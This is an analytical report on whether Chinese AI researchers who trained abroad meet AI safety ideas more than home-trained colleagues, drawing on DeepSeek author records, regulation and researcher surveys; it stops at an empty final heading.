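# Foreign-trained and home-trained researchers in Chinese AI labs: contact with AI safety ideas

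## Returnees, home-trained researchers and the ways safety ideas reach a lab

Chinese AI labs employ both researchers who returned after studying or working abroad, often in the United States, and researchers who have studied and worked only in China. Universities, companies and non-profits in the United States and Britain produced much of the early writing on AI safety, meaning work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Researchers who lived in those countries may have encountered these ideas earlier than colleagues who stayed in China, and may take them more seriously. If so, a lab's hiring could affect how its leaders and staff think about risk. No known study has tested this directly. The available evidence is indirect and comes from staff records, surveys, lab visits, public statements and research papers.

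Most of it concerns nine organisations:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, an openly released reasoning model.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also in Beijing, makes the GLM models and went by the name Zhipu AI until 2025.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, works on models that handle video and sound as well as text.
- Alibaba's Qwen team builds open models for the e-commerce group, which has its headquarters in Hangzhou.
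- ByteDance Seed is the model-building team at TikTok's parent company.
- Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models.
- 01.AI is a Beijing start-up that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded in 2023.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-affiliated institute that publishes a good deal of safety research.

### Who counts as a returnee

A returnee is a researcher from China who took a degree or held a research job abroad and now works in China. The Chinese term is *haigui*, a pun on the word for sea turtle. A home-trained researcher has studied and worked only at institutions in China. Many careers fit neither description neatly, and people who count returnees define the term differently.

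Shanghai offers returnees residence permits, business support and other benefits. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *鼓励留学人员来上海工作和创业的若干规定* (2026), its rules for attracting people who studied abroad, covers anyone who went abroad to study and earned a foreign bachelor's degree or higher. It also covers visiting scholars who already had a Chinese degree and then spent at least a year at a foreign university or research institute. A staff-census form, Hunan University of Science and Technology's *身份解释及认定* (2016), used a looser definition that required only a year or more of overseas education of any kind.

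Social scientists seldom see researchers' diplomas, so they rely on affiliation records, the institutions that researchers list on their papers. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy, is based on a working paper in which economists inferred ethnicity from names and counted an ethnically Chinese scientist as a returnee once the scientist's affiliation moved from overseas to China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used the same kind of record to reconstruct the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. The two approaches classify borderline cases differently.

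| Case | Under Shanghai's rules | In an affiliation record |
|---|---|---|
| A year as a visiting scholar abroad | Returnee, if the visit produced results | Returnee, if a paper names the host university |
| An internship at a foreign company | Not a returnee, unless the company's lab passes as a research institute | Returnee, if a paper names the company |
| A Hong Kong degree | Returnee, because Hong Kong lies outside the mainland border | Depends on whether the analyst codes Hong Kong as China |
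| A foreign bachelor's degree, then a Chinese doctorate | Returnee | Usually home-trained, since few undergraduates publish |
| A foreign university's degree from a campus inside China | Not a returnee, because the student never left | Depends on how the database lists the campus |

The bottom row is a real category because Johns Hopkins, New York University and Duke all have campuses in China, as the World Economic Forum's *Chinese grads return home with degrees and disillusionment* (2017) noted.

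Researchers' contact with safety ideas probably depends less on whether they earned a foreign degree than on where they were and for how long. A summer intern at an American AI company could easily hear more about safety than someone who spent three years on an engineering degree in a town with no AI lab. Short stays are common. Of the 49 DeepSeek authors for whom Zegart and Johnston found any American affiliation, 31 had only one year on record. A count of returnees therefore includes both people who built careers abroad and people who stayed only briefly.

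### AI safety and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works with Chinese labs and regulators, distinguishes the two in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It uses "AI safety" for protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and "AI security" for protection of the systems themselves from attack, such as theft of a model's weights. It writes "safety/security" where the context does not make clear which is meant.

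The choice between "security" and "safety" matters in translating the title of China's national standard for chatbots and similar services. The Chinese drafters gave the standard an English title beginning "Basic security requirements", as the cybersecurity standards committee had done for the earlier technical document on which they built, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). Translators for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology instead titled their English version the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). They explain in a note that the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate sabotage.

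An English reader would not guess from either title what the standard covers. Companies must show that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs are free of 31 listed risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", as Alex Colville points out in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Readers would be badly wrong to conclude from the word "safety" in the title that the companies that helped draft the standard were working on loss of control. In conversation, too, an engineer who tells a visitor that the company takes *anquan* seriously may mean bioweapons, hacked servers or banned political speech.

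### Exposure, risk view and conduct

Discussions of Chinese labs often conflate exposure, risk views and conduct, which can vary independently. Exposure is contact with safety ideas through reading, teaching, colleagues, conferences or dialogues, whether or not the person accepts them. A risk view is what a person believes about how likely and how serious harm from AI is. Conduct is what people and labs do, including the tests they run, the research they publish and the releases they hold back.

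Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University and the director of a large AI lab, had encountered AI safety ideas but did not treat them as urgent. In 2021 Gao coauthored a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas. The paper described how such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and held that without countermeasures the result "will inevitably be catastrophic". Yet according to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Gao called AGI a distant possibility at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, while other speakers pressed for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Gao clearly accepts the danger in principle. A researcher who read the safety literature and was unconcerned by it would be a clearer example, but people seldom publish that reaction.

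Lab leaders can also express more concern about safety than their companies' work reflects. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, signed a statement in March 2024 on red lines that AI development should not cross. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from a summit in Seoul. That August, Sheehan observed that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety work compared with their American counterparts. The example is imperfect because Sheehan was describing the companies as a group, a firm may do safety work it never publishes, and a signature is only a rough guide to what the signer believes.

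Safety work that reflects no particular view of AI risk is the easiest to find, because regulation requires it. A company that wants to launch a model legally in China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refreshed every month. Engineers will build the same question bank whether they worry about human extinction or dismiss the idea.

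This makes public commitments hard to interpret. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, pledged to test their models for *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville replied that ten of the 17 had helped write the regulator's standards, and so probably understood the word as the Party does. Colville has the stronger argument about what the companies had to do, but the pledge doesn't show what their researchers privately believe.

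### How the ideas arrive

Of the usual routes, only a job with a foreign employer normally requires having lived abroad, and even that has large exceptions. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, is a typical example of this route. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Chinese AI*, he said he started at Tsinghua University in Beijing, moved to a policy post at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then at Oxford, and consulted for OpenAI in 2019 on how to release early language models before founding Concordia AI in Beijing. But foreign companies also hire inside China, so a researcher can pick up a foreign employer's habits without leaving the country. Microsoft Research Asia, for example, was among the 11 main safety research groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024. Chinese companies also employ researchers abroad, and Concordia AI found that staff in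 the United States had done ByteDance Research's safety work.

Students can learn about AI safety from supervisors and courses without living abroad, though their teachers may have spent years overseas. Andrew Yao spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, before returning to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua. He created the Yao Class there, a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups, and began raising safety in public talks around 2020. A student of Yao's who never left Beijing may have heard the case for AI risk from a more authoritative source than most doctoral students in California did. Most of the safety groups on Concordia AI's list are at Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

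Reading about AI safety requires an internet connection and usually some English. Research papers are open to anyone, and so are system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model and what dangers they found. Chinese researchers clearly read this material. Sheehan notes that their safety papers often build on work from Western universities, and a team at Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese institute set out to improve on Constitutional AI, a training method from the American company Anthropic. X, where much of the field's informal debate happens, is harder to reach because the authorities block it in mainland China and users need a virtual private network. People who have lived abroad are more likely to have an account and know whom to follow, but living abroad isn't necessary. Some material is also available in Chinese, including translations of Nick Bostrom's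 *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two of the best-known books on the dangers of advanced AI.

Conferences in Beijing brought in foreign speakers, whom home-trained researchers could hear without going abroad. In June 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, held a full-day event on the safety of the most advanced models, where Chinese and Western computer scientists spoke with each other. A year later, its annual conference included a safety panel with the American physicist Max Tegmark.

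Dialogues are more exclusive because participants need an invitation, and invitations go to eminent people, many of whom happen to have had careers abroad. In a track 2 dialogue, experts from different countries meet without speaking for their governments; in track 1.5, officials attend as well. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace how a small, internationally connected circle that included Yao brought ideas home from such meetings and, in February 2025, launched a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, though development comes before *anquan* in the Chinese name.

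Regulation affects everyone who works on a public product, wherever they studied. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI all helped draft the 2025 standard. So far, regulation has introduced a narrow set of safety ideas. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #21*, the final versions of the first national standards deal with current harms and do not address emerging risks from the most advanced models. That may be changing, since Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in a newer standards roadmap.

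### What a fair comparison would need

In an ideal study, researchers would recruit a few hundred machine-learning students at the same Chinese universities, all of whom had applied to go abroad. Before any of them left, the researchers would ask what they had read about AI risk and what they thought of it, then follow them all for ten years, into the labs. Where chance decided who went, through a refused visa or a scholarship cut-off, comparing those who left with those who stayed would come close to an experiment. The researchers would need to measure exposure to safety ideas, views on risk and conduct separately.

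A study of whether hiring mix matters would also have to follow several labs as their leaders changed, because one returnee chief scientist may have more influence than fifty returnee engineers. VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation*, which covers economic research on Chinese listed companies, already makes some of the right distinctions. It separates study abroad from work abroad, and managers from other employees, but the outcome it measures is patents.

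Without such a study, any comparison of the returnees and home-trained researchers now in post involves people who differ in many other ways, including age. More than 80 percent of Chinese students abroad now go home, against about 30 percent in the early 2000s, according to education ministry figures that Wain-Williams cites. Returning was therefore a minority choice for a returnee who is now fifty, but the usual one for a returnee who is twenty-six. The younger returnee also trained after ChatGPT had made AI risk a common topic of conversation.

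Foreign-trained researchers also tend to be more senior. In a 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart found that the 80 DeepSeek authors with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. Packer reports in *Foreign education preference persists in Chinese recruitment* that elite Chinese universities still tend to prefer academics with overseas training. Senior people get the conference invitations and the journalists' calls, so if returnees appear more often in public debates about AI risk, rank alone might explain it.

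Job role can mislead in a similar way. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model listed 197 authors, of whom 30 worked only on data annotation and 17 only on business and compliance. Compliance staff deal with *anquan* daily because the law requires it, so grouping them with engineers would confuse the effect of a job with the effect of an education. Command of English is hard to account for because living abroad improves it, but it also makes people more likely to go. The two groups may differ less in their English than one would expect, because Chinese AI researchers generally publish in English wherever they trained.

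Students who go abroad tend to have money, good grades or a particular curiosity about the world, and any of these could make them more willing to read about AI risk even before they leave. Those who return are also a selected group, especially among the most highly trained. According to the SCCEI brief, roughly 83 percent of Chinese nationals with American science and engineering doctorates are still in the United States five years after earning them. The returnees in a Chinese lab who hold such doctorates are therefore a small fraction of their classmates. Those most worried about AI may have stayed in the United States to work on it, or those most worried about Chinese politics may have stayed for that reason, and nobody knows how either would skew the group that returned.

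The hardest problem in comparing the two groups is that they talk to each other. According to the same brief, three years after Chinese scientists first co-wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their research, measured by citations, was about 15 percent higher. The data come from chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and citations are a poor guide to opinions about AI. But if attitudes spread between colleagues as research skills seem to, a returnee who persuades a whole team will erase the difference that a survey of the team is meant to measure.

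## Staff records: how many researchers have studied or worked abroad

Outsiders have counted researchers in any detail at only one of the nine organisations, DeepSeek. Slightly more than half of its researchers with known careers seem never to have studied or worked outside China. Most of those with American experience had about a year of it. Both findings are shaky because they come from an automated database that has no record of many authors and has probably confused others with people of the same name.

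### Counting DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek publishes no staff list, but it names contributors on its papers. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 names on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research run by a non-profit. OpenAlex records the institutions listed on each author's papers and the years they appear. Zegart and Johnston used a script to put each author's institutions in date order, which produced a path such as China, United States, China. They counted authors whose institutions were all Chinese as having spent their whole careers in China.

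The researchers could not find profiles for about a dozen authors, and another ten had profiles that listed no institution, which left 201 authors. The June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution repeated the analysis with two more papers, on the V3.2 and V4 models, and a stricter rule for including authors.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
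| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2% of known) | 145 (53.5% of known) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24% of known) | 80 (30% of known) |
| Possible home-trained share of all authors | 50% to 60% | 41% to 65% |

The bottom row allows for authors with no known affiliation, who number 85 of 356 in the update. The home-trained share would be 41 percent (145 of 356) if all 85 had worked or studied abroad, and 65 percent (230 of 356) if none had. The update describes the home-trained share as slightly down on the year before, but the uncertainty from the missing data is many times larger than that change, and the true share may well have risen. Allowing for the missing authors in the same way puts the share with American experience between 22 and 46 percent.

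The true home-trained share is probably in the upper half of its range. The ten authors without institutions in 2025 had published about four papers each, and Zegart and Johnston thought they were likely to be junior. A junior researcher with a foreign doctorate would usually have published while earning it, leaving a record. This is only a guess about the other 75, and it is weaker for people who took a foreign master's degree, since many master's students never publish.

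The rise in American experience is harder to interpret. Between the two counts, the number of authors with any foreign affiliation rose from 90 to 126, and nearly all of the increase came from authors with American affiliations. DeepSeek may have started to hire more people who had studied or worked in the United States. OpenAlex may also have added American institutions to the profiles of people already at DeepSeek, and the figures for DeepSeek's core team suggest that something like this happened.

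### The core team, and people who share a name

In 2025, 31 people had appeared on all five papers, and Zegart and Johnston called them the Key Team. OpenAlex listed institutions for 28 of them, and only Chinese institutions for half of those 28. The Key Team in the update also has 31 people, who appeared on all seven papers, and the update puts ten of them in the home-trained group.

Ten out of 31 is 32 percent, but that figure is right only if every member now has a record. If the three who lacked one in 2025 still do, the share among members with records is ten out of 28, or 36 percent. The share among all 31 could then be as high as 42 percent, if those three trained in China.

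None of this explains why the number of home-trained members fell from 14 to 10. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the two teams of 31 should be the same people, unless the stricter inclusion rule changed the list. It seems much more likely that four members' database profiles changed than that four members took up posts abroad within about a year while still contributing to DeepSeek's models.

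OpenAlex uses software to decide which papers belong to which person, which is difficult with Chinese names because many different names look identical in the Latin alphabet. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States. According to Exovera's profile of DeepSeek (2025), Liang earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. For Zhenda Xie, another core member, the study lists eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles and Optica, a society for optics researchers. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, which relied on researchers' own web pages and professional profiles, instead lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate from Tsinghua.

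The 2025 study found American affiliations for eight core members and identifies seven of them. For six of the seven, including Liang and Xie, every degree that College Towns could find was Chinese. Some of the American affiliations may still be real, because a list of degrees can leave out a visit or an internship. For example, College Towns found that Zijun Liu, an R1 contributor, studied for a doctorate at Tsinghua and visited Stanford. But if all six are home-trained, 20 of the 28 core members in 2025 were home-trained, rather than 14.

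The study's full list of American institutions also looks odd for a company that builds language models. It includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, the organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. A few AI engineers may have begun in medicine or chemistry, but this many would be surprising.

Mixing up two people adds institutions to a profile, so it can make a home-trained researcher look like a returnee but not the reverse. Unpublished time abroad can make a returnee look home-trained, because a foreign degree that produced no paper doesn't appear in the profile. Mix-ups look like the bigger problem in the core team, which is another reason to think DeepSeek's home-trained share is above the 53.5 percent in the update.

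*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a summary of the study, puts the share of authors with any Chinese affiliation at 89 percent, but the full paper puts it at 98 percent. The higher figure must be right, because the paper names the only four authors out of 201 who had no Chinese affiliation.

Checking profiles by hand avoids most mix-ups between people with the same name, but it covers fewer people. College Towns looked for the 18 core contributors to R1 and found some education history for 12. Eleven had studied only at mainland universities, as far as their profiles showed. The twelfth, Junxiao Song, has a doctorate from Hong Kong, which College Towns counts as China but Shanghai's rules for returnees do not. Two researchers who worked on a DeepSeek model that handles images have foreign doctorates, Zizheng Pan from Monash University in Australia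 and Xingchao Liu from the University of Texas at Austin.

### Other labs

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for Moonshot, Z.ai, Qwen, ByteDance Seed or Tencent. These labs also name authors on many of their technical reports, so someone could repeat the DeepSeek count for them, preferably checking the results by hand.

The closest substitute is an atlas from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, which traces researchers at several Chinese labs from school through earlier jobs to their present team. About 63 percent of them show some sign of having attended a Chinese school. This is not the share who are home-trained, because it presumably includes people who went from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Stanford, and the atlas may lack education data for some of the remaining 37 percent. The newsletter also describes DeepSeek's core researchers as educated entirely in China, which matches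 the profiles College Towns found much better than it matches the OpenAlex data.

The atlas's largest foreign connection is Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing and has a mostly Chinese staff. College Towns repeatedly found links to the same lab. Xie interned there, and Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did a joint doctorate with the lab and Sun Yat-sen University. OpenAlex also lists Guo as having spent time at Microsoft Research in Britain. This may be correct, or the database may have assigned a Beijing lab to the wrong country.

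DeepSeek's figures are a poor guide to the other labs. Its founder has made a point of recruiting locally, so it may well have fewer returnees than most. But the labs draw partly on the same people. Tech Buzz China notes that former DeepSeek researchers lead work at ByteDance Seed and at Xiaomi, the phone maker.

### Researchers who come back from American labs

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that three headhunters had moved more than 30 researchers in a year. Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026) summarises a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report on the same kind of recruitment, in which recruiters in Beijing were offering Chinese-born engineers and researchers at Meta, Google and OpenAI Silicon Valley pay without the drawbacks of living there.

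Thirty people is a small number compared with the 356 authors on DeepSeek's papers alone. The total number of returnees must be larger, since the headhunters' figure leaves out other recruiters' clients and people who found jobs themselves, but the figure can't be used to estimate how much larger. These returnees matter to AI safety out of proportion to their number, because someone who has spent three years at OpenAI or Google has probably worked near colleagues who test models for dangerous abilities.

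Most of the leading Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 of them who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the country and ten had left for Chinese institutions. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Of the ten who went back, two founded start-ups and two others took leading roles at technology companies. Even a small number of returnees can therefore include several people who shape what a lab does. The study can't show whether departures sped up in 2026, and it excludes anyone who arrived after 2019.

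Researchers who never left China have also changed the hiring mix. The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to a September 2026 Carnegie China study covered in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The article attributes China's rise to Chinese researchers who choose to stay and work at home. Peking and Tsinghua universities now rank highest among the places where top AI researchers work, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

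Data from a leading AI conference in 2025 show a similar pattern. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the share of researchers with Chinese degrees who remained in China had more than doubled since 2019, and that around three-fifths continued their studies there. Nearly half of China's researchers in the data were still students, so the labs will be hiring from this group for years.

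Returns have grown too, at least in science as a whole. The SCCEI brief counts 31 scientists who returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of all returnees over that period came from the United States. The two trends are compatible because a lab could hire many home-trained graduates each year along with a few senior people from abroad. Its share of returnees would then fall even as their influence grew, and a single percentage for the whole staff would hide this.

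### Whom DeepSeek wants, and who may travel

In an interview that College Towns quotes, Liang said the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had no returnees and that "they are all local". Liang conceded that the world's top 50 experts might not be in China, but hoped that DeepSeek could train such people itself.

This may reflect a preference for youth and talent more than an objection to foreign training. Exovera reports Liang's view that experienced people suit short-term goals, while basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run. DeepSeek also holds regular recruitment events at Peking and Zhejiang universities, according to Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst quoted in College Towns. A company that recruits this way will end up with a mostly home-trained staff even if its managers have nothing against foreign degrees. Nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepSeek chose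 its staff for their views on AI risk.

Technical needs can also favor candidates with experience in China. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes a ByteDance Seed advertisement that gives priority to people who know how to run models on Ascend and Cambricon chips. Both are Chinese designs, and engineers would get that experience most easily in China. The advertisement doesn't mention where candidates should have studied, so a returnee who had used the chips would presumably qualify.

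Travel restrictions affect both groups once they have been hired. In May 2026, Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* cited a Bloomberg report that Beijing, to protect Chinese technology, was restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists and some academics. Semafor names only two companies and doesn't say how many people are affected, so its report doesn't show that Chinese AI researchers in general are unable to travel.

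Staff who need permission to travel will find it much harder to attend a conference in Vancouver or a safety workshop in London. Home-trained researchers may lose their first chance at direct contact with foreign colleagues. Returnees keep their old friends and reading habits, but their knowledge of what people in other labs worry about may go out of date. Bloomberg also suggested that the restrictions could make it harder for the companies to keep valuable engineers. The restrictions might also deter a Google researcher with family in California from accepting an offer from a lab in Hangzhou.

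### A foreign affiliation is not a measure of exposure

An affiliation shows that a person had an opportunity to come across AI safety ideas, but not whether they took it, and some institutions offered much better opportunities than others. The 49 DeepSeek authors with American records in 2025 were spread over 65 institutions in 26 states. Two had been at Stanford, one at the University of California, Berkeley and one at Google. None had been at OpenAI or Anthropic, according to these records. Even if every record were correct, most of these people would have been in places with little or no organised work on the dangers of advanced AI.

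Exposure to ideas about AI risk also depends on when a researcher was abroad. One long-staying author, B. Zhang, has affiliations with the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022. Someone there would have heard very little about AI risk from colleagues in 2007, but by 2022 anyone in a computer science department could hardly have avoided hearing about it. OpenAlex records the years, so a researcher could sort the authors by when and where they were abroad and mark the institutions that had a safety group at the time. Neither DeepSeek study does this, because both were about competition for talent.

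The records are just as uninformative about people who stayed in China, because they don't include courses, reading or conversations with supervisors. College Towns started from the hypothesis that DeepSeek's home-trained researchers had learned from professors with Western degrees, which proved mostly wrong. All three of the Tsinghua faculty supervisors it identified had taken their degrees in China, as had two of the three at Peking. Indirect contact through a foreign-trained teacher is therefore less common than one might assume, though a professor who has never lived abroad can still assign papers from Berkeley. An affiliation record might show a home-trained student who interned for a year at Microsoft Research Asia as having no foreign experience or, if the database put the lab in Britain, as having lived abroad.

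## Surveys: what researchers and students say about AI risk

Surveys can measure what researchers know about AI safety and how much it worries them, which affiliation records don't show. Nobody appears to have published a survey that compares returnees with home-trained researchers. In the closest one, from 2019, researchers with Chinese first degrees reported somewhat less familiarity with AI safety than those with American first degrees, but most of those with Chinese degrees seem to have been working outside China. Later surveys are larger, but they either combine China with the rest of Asia or report no results for China.

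### Familiarity with AI safety in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported the 2019 survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. They described AI safety research to respondents as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what their operators intend. Respondents then rated their familiarity with it from 0 (hearing of it for the first time) to 4 (had worked on it).

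The 56 respondents with American undergraduate degrees averaged 2.48, and the 42 with Chinese ones averaged 1.98, a difference of 0.50. Groups this small could differ by a fair amount through chance alone. The standard errors of the two averages are 0.15 and 0.17, so the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.06 to 0.94. The true gap could be anywhere from too small to matter to almost a full point.

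European graduates averaged 2.12, which was not significantly different from the average for Chinese graduates. American graduates may therefore have been unusually familiar with AI safety, rather than Chinese graduates unusually unfamiliar with it. This would make sense, since much of the early writing on the subject came from the United States.

The ratings are also a loose measure of exposure. Nobody tested what respondents knew, so two people who had read the same three papers might rate themselves 1 and 3. The definition was broad enough to include making models interpretable and protecting them against inputs designed to fool them, so a specialist in either could honestly answer 4 without having read anything about loss of control.

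### Most of the Chinese graduates had left China

About 39 percent of all respondents had first degrees from Asia, but only 12 percent worked there. The figures for China itself are less direct, because they come from questions about trust in the American and Chinese militaries that Zhang and colleagues asked only respondents who did research in one of the two countries. Ten of the 126 answers came from people working in China.

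The Chinese graduates in the survey were therefore mostly people who had gone abroad and were still there in 2019, though some will have returned since. These graduates are much more like the engineers whom recruiters from Beijing now approach in Silicon Valley than like DeepSeek's home-trained majority, a group the survey barely reached.

So the half-point gap can't show that researchers who stayed in China knew less about AI safety than those who left. If anything, it suggests that moving abroad didn't bring Chinese graduates up to the level of their American colleagues, although differences in age or research field could also explain it.

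### Priority, military uses and trust

Lower familiarity didn't go with a clearly lower opinion of safety research. Of all respondents, 68 percent said it should have "more" or "much more" priority than it did at the time. On a scale from -2 to 2, people with American degrees scored 0.09 higher than people with Asian degrees, after adjustment for gender, workplace and familiarity. The 95 percent interval runs from -0.31 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with a modest difference in either direction. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues grouped together graduates from all of Asia, not just China.

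Familiarity with AI safety made little difference to the priority score. Each extra point of familiarity went with a rise of about 0.10, so a half-point gap would predict a difference of 0.05 on a scale four points wide. People who were more familiar were more clearly in favour of discussing ethical implications before publishing research that might do harm.

For several questions, the paper lists separate averages for Chinese and American graduates. The intervals below combine the two groups' standard errors as before.

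| Question and scale | Chinese first degree | American first degree | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety (0 to 4) | 1.98 | 2.48 | -0.50 (-0.94 to -0.06) |
| Importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.53 | 2.19 | +0.34 (-0.01 to 0.69) |
| Support for work on lethal autonomous weapons (-2 to 2) | -0.89 | -1.24 | +0.35 (-0.10 to 0.80) |
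| Support for work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (-2 to 2) | 0.21 | -0.34 | +0.55 (0.07 to 1.03) |
| Support for work on military logistics (-2 to 2) | 0.38 | 0.77 | -0.39 (-0.75 to -0.03) |

Chinese graduates gave the higher rating to safe and aligned AI, the item closest to AI safety. Only 54 people answered that question and the interval just includes zero, so the result doesn't show that they cared more, though it makes it unlikely that they cared much less. None of these intervals is adjusted for the number of comparisons in the paper, and with dozens of comparisons, a few would look significant by chance.

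The questions on military work concerned the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the country where the respondent did research, so a Peking University graduate in California was giving an opinion on American ones. Reluctance to help a foreign military might explain why Chinese graduates were less supportive of logistics work, but not why they were more supportive of surveillance. Both groups opposed work on autonomous weapons, and the difference between them on that question could be due to chance. Views on military work are a poor guide to what someone thinks about accidents or loss of control.

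Trust in companies differed more. Respondents rated, from 0 to 3, how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. American graduates gave Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba an average of about 0.46 and Western technology companies about 1.16. Chinese graduates trusted both groups more, at about 1.29 and 1.56, but also rated the Western companies higher. Someone who trusts the developers may see less need for outside checks on them, so trust could affect views of risk even where familiarity with safety research doesn't.

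In the same survey, people with American degrees were about 0.36 points less trusting than people with Chinese degrees across all the organisations, including governments and scientific bodies. After accounting for where people got their degrees, working in the United States rather than China made almost no difference. Perhaps people form these attitudes early and keep them when they move. But the survey had so few respondents in China that it could easily have missed a quarter-point effect of where people work.

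### Asian graduates and the risk of extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent figures. It reports an October 2023 survey, conducted almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Some questions concerned existential risk, including one that asked a group of respondents to estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the species.

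The median answer to these extinction questions was 10 percent among people with undergraduate degrees from Asia, and 5 percent among those with degrees from North America and Europe. Asian graduates also expected machines to outperform humans at every task about 11 years sooner than everyone else. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 found a similar difference in timing between Asian and North American graduates.

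By this measure, people educated in Asia weren't less worried about extinction, though they may not have been much more worried either. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in every region. People educated in Asia gave a higher probability to an "extremely good" outcome, 15 percent compared with 10 percent for the others.

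None of these figures is for China alone. Chinese graduates presumably make up a large part of the Asian group, but Grace and colleagues combine them with graduates from India, South Korea, Japan and elsewhere. They also group people by where they studied and give no separate results for those who now work in China. Their anonymised data are public and may allow a finer breakdown.

Non-response also limits what the survey can show about labs. About 15 percent of the people contacted took part. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average, and industry's share of respondents was only 61 percent of its share of non-respondents. So the respondents probably include few of the engineers who build models at Alibaba or Moonshot.

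### Does familiarity lead to concern?

Hiring returnees can change a lab's views on risk through exposure to AI safety ideas only if learning about those ideas makes people more worried. Some surveys find that knowledge and worry go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to basic safety concepts, and that those least familiar with the concepts were the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

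Grace and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. The median estimate of extinction risk was 9 percent among respondents who had thought a lot about the issue and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. Another table implies a much larger gap, but that table is incompatible with the medians they report elsewhere.

Grace and colleagues point out that reading about AI risk may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. If reading causes the worry, working near a safety team at Google could change how a researcher thinks, and hiring several such researchers would bring some of that concern into a lab. If the worry comes first, working there matters less, because researchers already inclined to worry would find the literature even if they had stayed in Beijing.

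### What researchers name as their main worry

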